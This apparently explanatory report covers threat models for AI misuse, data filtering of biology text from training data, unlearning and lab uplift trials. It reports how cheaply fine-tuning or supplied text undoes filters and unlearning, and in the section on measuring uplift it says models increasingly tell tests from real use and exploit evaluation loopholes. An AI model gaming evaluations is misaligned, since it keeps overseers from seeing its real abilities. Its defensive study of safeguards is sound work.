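# Threat models for AI risks that come from general capabilities rather than dangerous facts

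## Threat models, and the difference between dangerous facts and general skills

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what now stops them. Engineers have long written threat models for banks, power stations and computer networks. Developers of general-purpose AI (models that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer) now write them too, because a model that helps a student or a programmer might also help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. The conclusions affect whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Most of this work is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to require parts of it by law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

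An AI model can contribute to harm by supplying a specific fact that a person lacked. It can also contribute through general skills, such as reasoning, planning, coding and troubleshooting, which are as useful in a harmful project as in any other. Most real cases involve both, and the balance between them greatly affects how to test for the risk and which protections will work.

### The parts of a threat model

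If a gang wants to defraud pensioners abroad by telephone, the gang is the *actor*, the money is its *goal*, and what the victims lose is the *harm*. The *pathway* is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur: the gang must get phone numbers, sound convincing in the victims' language, persuade them to transfer their savings, and move the money before a bank freezes it. If the gang has only two fluent speakers, the calls are its *bottleneck*, the step in a pathway that most limits a given actor. The *baseline* is what the gang could manage without an AI model, perhaps by hiring speakers or using ordinary translation software. A fluent voice model would help this gang a good deal but would hardly help a rival gang that grew up speaking the language, so a threat model needs a particular actor and not just "criminals".

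The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds its advice to AI developers from nearly the same parts. The latest version of this voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is the second draft NIST has released for comment. ("Dual-use" means useful for both harmful and ordinary purposes, and a foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose one.) It recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile covers the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. One ability can need several profiles because different actors may use it differently, as a criminal organisation and a state would with automatic discovery of software flaws.

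Going task by task matters because, as NIST points out, an AI model usually helps with only some of the tasks in the chain. The rest may need premises, materials, a means of distribution or luck in the physical world. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST sorts the obstacles into technical ones (the science is hard), operational ones (equipment, money, time, suppliers who screen their customers) and motivational ones (fear of getting caught, or the belief that the project is too difficult to be worth trying). AI models reduce technical obstacles most readily. They cannot supply a laboratory, but they may help someone make do with less, and more people may attempt a project if it looks manageable. NIST also distinguishes states, which have teams of scientists and specialised facilities, from three illustrative non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding,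 a single trained scientist, and a loner or small group with little expertise.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno and published by the Washington think tank CSIS in August 2026, describes a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents difficulty, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, including expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Almost every actor already has some of the rungs. AI adds some of the missing ones, and the gap that remains is the actor's distance to harm. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment perfectly well, but the reader would still need centrifuges. On this account, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on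 a credible pathway to harm. The capability becomes significant when it widens the set of people who could cause the harm, or makes the harm substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide.

The gate is a simplification. It implies that an actor either reaches it or falls short, but most real attempts have some chance of working, and AI help often shifts that chance without making an impossible attempt possible.

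### Measuring what a model adds

*Uplift* is how much better an actor does at a task with the model than with the best alternative. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other models already allow. NIST applies its guidance to marginal risk throughout. For each threat profile, a developer should estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and compare that with what the actor could do using existing models and other digital tools. The developer should also consider how many such actors there may be and what obstacles they already face. A model can therefore be highly capable in an alarming subject and still add little risk, if a free tool gives the same help or the actors never needed any.

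A weakness of this approach is that the baseline includes existing models, so it rises with each release. If each of ten successive models raises an actor's chance of success by a tenth over the model before it, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the original chance by about 2.6. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI, shows this cumulative increase, and a careful assessment would give both figures.

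Measuring uplift requires a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do when it is made to try its best. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. NIST advises testers to adjust prompts, add supporting software and retrain the model where that improves its score. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should allow for the difference when they interpret the result. It is hard to know when to stop, because when a model fails a task, a better prompt, another tool or a few more tries might have changed the outcome. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, call this the capability elicitation problem and cite a finding that models did better on a task when the prompt began with "Take a deep breath". Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models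 to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

Capability, or what a model is able to do, differs from *propensity*, or what it tends to do. A model with no bad propensity of its own may still be dangerous if it obediently helps a malicious user.

Testers seldom try the harmful task itself. Many use a *proxy benchmark*, a set of harmless questions or tasks whose scores stand in for a dangerous ability. Others run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The best way to run these studies is still unsettled. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened for comment a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in which "SI" stands for super intelligence.

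A third measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Later models have far exceeded that figure. CSIS cites a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which found that the length of cyber tasks models complete on their own had been doubling every few months. Although the time horizon doesn't measure dangerous knowledge, it matters for threat models because a model that can work longer without help can take an actor through several steps in a row.

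Developers use *capability thresholds* to tie such results to consequences. These are specified levels of ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. Some developers also write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting.

### Facts, skills and laboratory technique

A *knowledge-dependent risk* grows mainly because a model supplies specific dangerous information. A *capability-dependent risk* grows mainly because a model has broadly useful skills such as reasoning, planning or coding. A rough test is to imagine deleting a short list of facts from the model and changing nothing else. The risk depended on knowledge if it falls back to the baseline, and on general skill if the model remains nearly as useful to the actor.

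Both definitions include the word "mainly" because skills and facts are of little use without each other. The best example of a mixture is tacit laboratory skill, the know-how that scientists pick up by practice and rarely write down, such as what a healthy culture looks like or which of several possible causes to suspect when an experiment fails. NIST lists tacit knowledge and troubleshooting among the technical barriers to chemical and biological weapons. Some of this know-how consists of unwritten facts, which a model that had read enough could pass on as tips. Diagnosing a failure from somebody's description is closer to reasoning, because no document contains the answer for that particular experiment. Some of the know-how is also manual skill, which advice can only partly teach. For this reason, CSIS cautions that better written protocols are not the same as completed biological work.

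A risk may also depend on knowledge with one generation of models and on capability with the next, even if the weapon and the attacker stay the same. A weak model cannot provide a fact it lacks, but a stronger one may work it out from other things it knows, or find it online and recognise what it has found. This is an obvious worry for data filtering, which removes dangerous text from a model's training data.

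### The arithmetic of a pathway

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. For harms that people cause on purpose, the probability can be broken down further:

**Risk = the sum, over all actors, of N × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ) × H**

N is the number of attempts an actor makes in some period, such as a year. Each p is the probability that the actor gets through one step, given success in the steps before it, and k is the number of steps. H is the harm that a successful attempt does. Marginal risk is this total with the model available minus the total without it. A model can raise N by making a project look feasible, the p's by helping with the steps, and H by increasing the scale. The two examples below change only the p's and treat the steps as independent, a simplification that is not always reasonable when estimating real cyberattack risk.

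In the missing-fact pathway, an actor must complete five steps. Four of them each succeed with probability 0.8, but the fifth succeeds with probability only 0.05 because the actor lacks one piece of information. The overall probability of success is 0.8⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.02. If a model supplies the fact and the fifth step's probability rises to 0.8, the overall probability becomes 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which is sixteen times as high. If the model withholds the fact, the overall probability stays at about 0.02.

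The general-help pathway also has five steps, but the actor is mediocre at all of them, with a 0.5 chance of success at each. Overall success is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. A model that knows no secrets but is a good assistant raises the chance at each step to 0.7. Each improvement is modest, but together they raise overall success to 0.168, more than five times the original figure. If the developer completely blocks the model's help at one step, overall success falls only to 0.7⁴ × 0.5, or 0.120, which is still nearly four times the original figure.

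| Pathway and situation | Step probabilities | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact, no model | four at 0.8, one at 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Missing fact, model supplies it | five at 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Missing fact, model withholds it | four at 0.8, one at 0.05 | 0.02 |
| General help, no model | five at 0.5 | 0.031 |
| General help at every step | five at 0.7 | 0.168 |
| General help blocked at one step | four at 0.7, one at 0.5 | 0.120 |
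| General help blocked at three steps | two at 0.7, three at 0.5 | 0.061 |

The numbers are invented, but some results, such as the effect of the actor, do not depend on the exact values. An expert who already knows the missing fact starts at 0.33, and the model adds nothing. NIST calls this the counterfactual effect, and it is why the formula sums over actors one at a time.

Physical obstacles work differently. Suppose one step of the general-help pathway needs a scarce material, so the actor has only a 0.05 chance of completing it, and the model cannot raise that chance. Help with the other four steps still multiplies the actor's overall chance of success by almost four, but only from 0.003 to 0.012. Reporting only the ratio would alarm people more than it should, while reporting only the final figure would hide how much now depends on keeping that material scarce.

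### Consequences for evidence and safeguards

Evidence for the missing-fact pathway is fairly easy to gather. A tester has to establish whether the model gives the fact and whether the actor could have got it elsewhere, and a set of questions can largely settle both. Even a trial with people could be small. Detecting a rise in the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.8 at the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance, 80 per cent power) takes fewer than ten participants in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 takes about 93, and that covers only one step of the general-help pathway, where the result would look modest even though the actor's overall chances had quintupled. Tests of single steps are better at ruling danger out, since a model that doesn't help with an indispensable step leaves that obstacle in place. But NIST notes that tests easier than the real task now have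 limited use in much of chemistry and biology, because leading models often match human experts on them. The remaining options are to test long stretches of the pathway or to observe people working with models, and NIST considers the second the only directly meaningful measure for many tasks. Even that gives little idea of N, the number of attempts. Evidence for N has to come from what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use, meaning what malicious actors do with models in practice, which those actors have strong reasons to hide.

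A bare test score settles very little of this. CSIS proposes that a dangerous-capability evaluation should report six things:

1. the harmful outcome in question, and the threshold at which it counts as feasible;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
4. how much this changes the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, or the expertise it requires;
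5. the human work and physical constraints that remain;
6. whether the same ability could also strengthen the defence.

Most of these items correspond to parts of the formula. The second sets the starting probabilities, the third and fourth cover what the model changes, and the fifth covers the steps it doesn't change. The formula has no term for the last item, though it matters most for general skills. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can find them for the software's owner, who may then repair them and lower an attacker's chances.

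The right safeguard also depends on the pathway. Where one missing fact is the bottleneck, a developer can filter it out of the training data, train the model to refuse requests for it, or block answers that contain it. Ordinary users lose little, since hardly any of them need it. These measures work only while the fact is hard to get elsewhere, and one *open-weight model*, a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, may be enough to make it easy to get. Where the risk comes from general help, the same measures are a worse choice, because the chance of success returns to 0.031 only once the model refuses to help with all five steps, and by then it also refuses a lot of honest work. Of the five practices in GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, data filtering suits the missing-fact case best. Monitoring and access control are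 more useful against general help, because they concern who is using a model and for what. The strictest form of access control is *vetted access*, which gives a model, or its full abilities, only to users whom the developer has checked. Another option is to leave the model alone and make one of the steps harder to carry out in the real world. In the general-help pathway, lowering the chance of success at a single step to about 0.13 cancels the model's help at the other four. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the particular barrier that AI is weakening, and some of its examples have little to do with the model, such as screening the customers and orders of companies that make synthetic DNA.

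## Filtering dangerous biology text out of training data

Researchers have tested data filtering most closely in biology. In the threat model, someone without specialist training downloads an open-weight model and asks it about dangerous pathogens. The developer cannot see the conversation or take the model back. Training the model to refuse achieves little, because anyone with the parameters can train the refusals away. But if the model never learned the material, there may be nothing for a clever prompt or a little retraining to recover.

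### The WMDP-Bio questions

To test a filter, researchers need a measure of dangerous knowledge that is safe to publish. Many use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. According to Scale AI's research site, Scale Labs, a consortium of academics and technical consultants developed the questions and removed sensitive information before releasing them. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers six topics, including dual-use virology and the viral vectors that carry genes into cells. One question asks which vector works in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would need to know.

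A high score therefore means that a model has stored facts that sit close to dangerous ones. It doesn't show that the model could plan a project, read a photograph of a failed experiment or use software tools, or that written knowledge leads to success in the laboratory. Scores on such tests also tend to rise with general ability, and the questions are partly guessable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. They made two harder versions. One keeps only the 868 questions left after they discarded those that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

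### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

The team, mostly from the non-profit group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Their filter has two stages. First, they used an existing model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany WMDP-Bio, and searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents were not flagged and went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on roughly 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish biothreat proxy text from ordinary biology and from everything else. Limiting the classifier to flagged documents saves computation. Running it took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation used to train a model, and the whole filtering job took about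 a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from general web text and the last 50 billion from a mix with more instructional and specialist material. In the strictest version, the team didn't use the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the first phase and 9.36 per cent in the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second phase only. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase, which lowered the share removed to 4.96 per cent and showed that a keyword list alone discards a lot of harmless science.

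When the test hid the answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though the best methods applied after training lowered the score further. The team saw no loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

The set-up favoured the filter. The keyword list came from the benchmark's own companion documents, so the filter and the test share a vocabulary. A developer trying to remove real weapons information would have no such collection and would have to decide which biology counts as dangerous, a problem that O'Brien and colleagues openly set aside. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their own training data,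 but when *Deep Ignorance* was published, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged success.

### Undoing the filter, and undoing unlearning

The obvious attack on an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which is further training on texts the attacker chooses. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps (parameter updates, each on a batch of 16 passages), or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards.

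Those safeguards are forms of *unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. Li and colleagues released a well-known method, RMU, together with WMDP. It trains a model until hazardous text produces random internal activity while ordinary text is processed as before. Circuit breaking, the main comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, also pushes the internal activity on harmful text away from its original pattern. Both methods can produce low scores on dangerous questions, but a few dozen to a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually bring the knowledge back. The common explanation is that unlearning changes the network only slightly and leaves the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text, not selected for biology, rapidly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

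*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports that a new unlearning method lowers WMDP accuracy more than RMU does on two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, and preserves general knowledge slightly better. A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a method has erased the knowledge or only suppressed it. Trying to restore the knowledge by retraining the model is a much better test.

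Requiring 10,000 steps of fine-tuning adds very little to the cost of undoing a filter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts one such run at about 50 dollars of computing time and the cost of reversing the safeguard at under 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more. They hope instead that the necessary data will be hard to obtain. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a collection of truly dangerous texts would probably be harder to assemble, although nobody knows how good it would have to be. On this view, a filter protects against someone who has the model but lacks the documents, and much less against a group that already has a biologist and a library.

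### Models that learn from genes and proteins

Some biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Developers often release these models openly, and filtering the training data has been the favoured safeguard. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applies it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a genome model. Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants.

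Fine-tuning easily undid the filter's effect for viruses closely related to those in the fine-tuning data. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the sequences of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. Fine-tuning was less effective for more distantly related viruses. When the researchers withheld a whole genus from fine-tuning, 1,000 steps improved prediction by only about 20 per cent in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

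Wei and colleagues also tested how well the filtered model could predict the effects of mutations. The correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was initially 0.034, close to useless, and rose to 0.164 after about 29 chip-hours of fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, a simple statistical readout fitted to the model's internal activity reached 0.159, roughly the same as a model trained on unfiltered data, so the initial score had understated what the filtered model contained. Still, a correlation of 0.16 is weak for any model, and Wei and colleagues stress that nothing they found amounts to a real-world threat.

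Evo 2 has no version trained without the filter, so this study could not show how much performance the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison with protein models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23. Filtering thus became more effective with size and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, for at most $80 at the largest size.

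That price doesn't include finding the data, which for proteins is mostly public. It also rose steeply with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Each configuration was trained only once, so the trend is less certain than it looks in the smooth figures. Filtering out some viral families had little effect on performance on the others, and the models needed examples from a family to become good at it. Controlling who can obtain sequence data for a few dangerous families could therefore help defenders more than filtering any single model's training data.

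### Information placed in front of the model

A simpler way around filtering, which needs no retraining, is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they could still understand facts they had not learned in training. Any model with a search tool is in a similar position whenever the information is online.

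Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes the topic, wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The team also trained models on false biology, to misinform them rather than just leave them ignorant. This failed and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the fake documents what writing on the subject sounds like.

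O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the same tool, so the model adds little. This is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing when the hard part is knowing what to look for, reconciling twenty papers and applying them to a particular problem. The model contributes general skill to that work, which a biology filter does not remove. This weakness can even be useful to a company that hosts its own model, because the company could train on filtered data and connect the model to a library of sensitive papers only for users it has checked.

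### Filtering by the word, and knowledge in removable parts

Later work has made filtering more precise. A document about vaccine prices may contain two sentences of virology, and a document filter has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their largest model, in a range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, showed the effect of token filtering: an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Matching a document-filtered model took about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and did slightly worse in biology and not measurably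 worse in other sciences.

The factor of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from what remains in the data. It doesn't measure how hard an attack would be, because an attacker can supply the missing text. In fine-tuning tests at the same model size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to return to normal as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. The margin for document filtering is far narrower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Small increases in the classifier's labeling error rate also made the filter much weaker. A stricter cut-off could compensate, but the model would become somewhat worse at everything else.

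Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a company that also wants a version for virologists has to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to avoid this by confining each sensitive topic to its own removable parameters. GRAM adds a small module for each topic to every layer of the network. When virology text appears in training, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared parameters learn from it only some of the time. Deleting the module after training removes most of what the model learned about virology.

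The GRAM experiments used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each topic making up about 0.25 per cent of the data. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the topic out, and required one training run instead of five. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM removed the topics more thoroughly than filtering did. The filtered models still performed as well on those topics as an ordinary model does 85 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 60 per cent for GRAM. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, so the whole network learns from it, whereas in GRAM that learning seems to collect in the module that already specialises in virology.

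Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, giving 16 versions of one model, which would suit vetted access. But the evidence for durability is thin, because Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens in their fine-tuning attacks, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says in its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, that none of its production models use GRAM and that they may never do so.

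### Why the method works for facts and fails for bad manners

Filtering has worked poorly against toxic language. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and these models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than ordinary models. A second team found much the same. Both teams suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. If so, removing biothreat text should also have backfired, but it did not.

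O'Brien and colleagues propose that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A propensity such as rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost any sample of human writing. But a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it. Filtering should therefore suppress the fact and leave the propensity intact. They rightly present this as speculation, because the contrasting results come from different models, filters and tests.

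Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from models' training data, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. These filtered models learned this better than an unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to separate words it saw in training from words it didn't. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because a toxic sentence uses words the model has also seen in harmless text. It also works poorly within the removed subject, where the filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

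### Whether a filter could remove coding or planning

On this hypothesis, filtering works when the target is precise and comes from a small part of the data. Coding and planning meet neither condition. Programs make up a large share of many training sets, and nearly every recipe, court judgment or repair manual contains some planning. Even the crude keyword filter for biology removed about one document in twelve. A filter for planning would have to remove a large part of the written record, and a filter for coding would remove a skill that customers pay for. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report uses strong coding as its example of this trade-off. None of the filtering studies tried to train a strong general model without code, and perhaps nobody will, because coding is so commercially valuable.

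Filtering could instead remove only a harmful branch of the skill, but this runs into transfer, the tendency of a model to learn one thing from data about another. In the protein study, models trained without viral proteins still improved on viral mutations as they grew, by about 36 per cent as much as unfiltered models did (margin of error 13 to 60 per cent). Roland and colleagues found a similar effect with children's stories. Small models trained without stories on a given theme still predicted such stories about as well as an ordinary model does some 65 per cent of the way through training, because most of the task is just English. Larger filtered models fall further behind ordinary models of their size on the missing topic, but Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms they are still better at it than smaller ones.

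The closest test for code is the Lisp module. Roland and colleagues kept other programming languages in the general data and chose Lisp as a stand-in for a rare or proprietary codebase. Its removal suggests that a developer can remove a single programming language. It is weak evidence about removing programming ability, because they measured how well the model predicts Lisp text, not whether it can solve a problem in Lisp with a manual in the prompt. They warn that any method of this kind may fail because wanted and unwanted capabilities are entangled. Rathi and Radford describe a related difficulty. Their classifier finds text *about* a subject, but the text that makes a model good at something may be about something else.

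Two further parts of the argument remain untested: how later training affects filtered models, and whether filtering works in larger models than those studied so far. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from training after the initial phase, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. Filtering the original text doesn't affect skills that a model acquires at that stage, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation they achieved. In every scaling study so far, filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest language model in those studies had 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a handful that a search tool retrieves.

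For cybersecurity, a direct experiment would be to train two capable coding models, one of them without any text about security, and count the flaws each finds in unfamiliar software. Roland and colleagues came closest, but they measured only how well small models predict the text of security papers.

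## Randomised trials of AI help with laboratory biology

The filtering studies measured what a model knows. They did not measure how much that knowledge, or the model's general skill at explaining and troubleshooting, helps someone doing laboratory work. The most direct test is to put people in a laboratory, give half of them a model and count how many succeed. Few groups have done this because it is slow and expensive. More have asked people to write plans or answer questions at a computer, and some of these cheaper trials have found far larger effects than the laboratory trials.

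### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials use the same design as randomised trials in medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model, decide at random who gets an AI model, and compare how many in each group succeed. If participants chose for themselves whether to use AI, those who did might also be more patient or scientifically minded, and the comparison would mix the effects of those traits with the effect of the model.

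The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) Their actor is a novice who tries to learn laboratory virology alone. They recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means new to the bench and not necessarily new to the subject. Other teams draw the line elsewhere. For a trial of attack planning at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set a floor as well as a ceiling: the biology participants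 needed at least one college course in the field but could not have finished a degree in it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

In the Cambridge trial, the control group had search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked email and messaging to stop them asking friends for help. The organisers also blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. The trial therefore compares using these models with using the internet without any AI, rather than with using the models people already have.

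The organisers defined success in advance using measurements a machine could make, such as the share of cells still alive in a sample. Participants submitted samples under code names, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before the assessors saw them. The trial ran for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. They received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

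It would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so the five tasks stood in for the steps of *reverse genetics*, building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants grew a human cell line that had tested negative for pathogens, assembled DNA in a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria, and produced a gene therapy virus that cannot replicate by itself. The organisers kept the tasks biologically separate so that their products would not be hazardous in combination.

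A task can be safe and still be a poor way to measure how much AI helps. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that almost nobody in the control group should be able to finish the task, since a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. They also want tasks to match the threat model, have an objective measure of success, and split into segments so that a person who fails one part can still attempt the next. The task in their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was, by their own account, too easy, while the task in the Cambridge trial was too hard.

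### What happened in the 153-person trial

The main measure was completion of all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the completion rates for each task. The last column, from the paper, shows the probability of a gap at least as favourable to the models as the one observed if they made no difference.

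| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.76** |

The lack of a significant effect does not show that the models had no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

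The best evidence that models helped comes from the cell culture task. People with models finished it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but the comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, and Hong and colleagues ran several such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

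Because so few participants finished, the team also pooled the results using a statistical model that shares information across the five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI help multiplied the success rate by 1.32 for completing the core sequence (plausible range 0.69 to 2.35) and by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). The team devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The upper limit is probably the most useful result, since it makes it unlikely that help from mid-2025 models tripled the average novice's success rate on a typical task.

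People with models also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, all except the final completion of the cloning task. For example, they requested their first cloning materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

The table also shows that more people finished every step than would be expected if skill at cloning and skill at virus production were unrelated. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so the expected completion rate would be roughly the cloning rate multiplied by the virus production rate, or about 2 per cent in the control group and 3 per cent in the group with models. The actual rates were two to three times as high. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that success clustered in a few able people, and that treating the steps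 of a pathway as independent would understate what those people can do.

The results surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the outcome was known. The median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with models. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 8 and 16 per cent.

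### How many people a trial needs

A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

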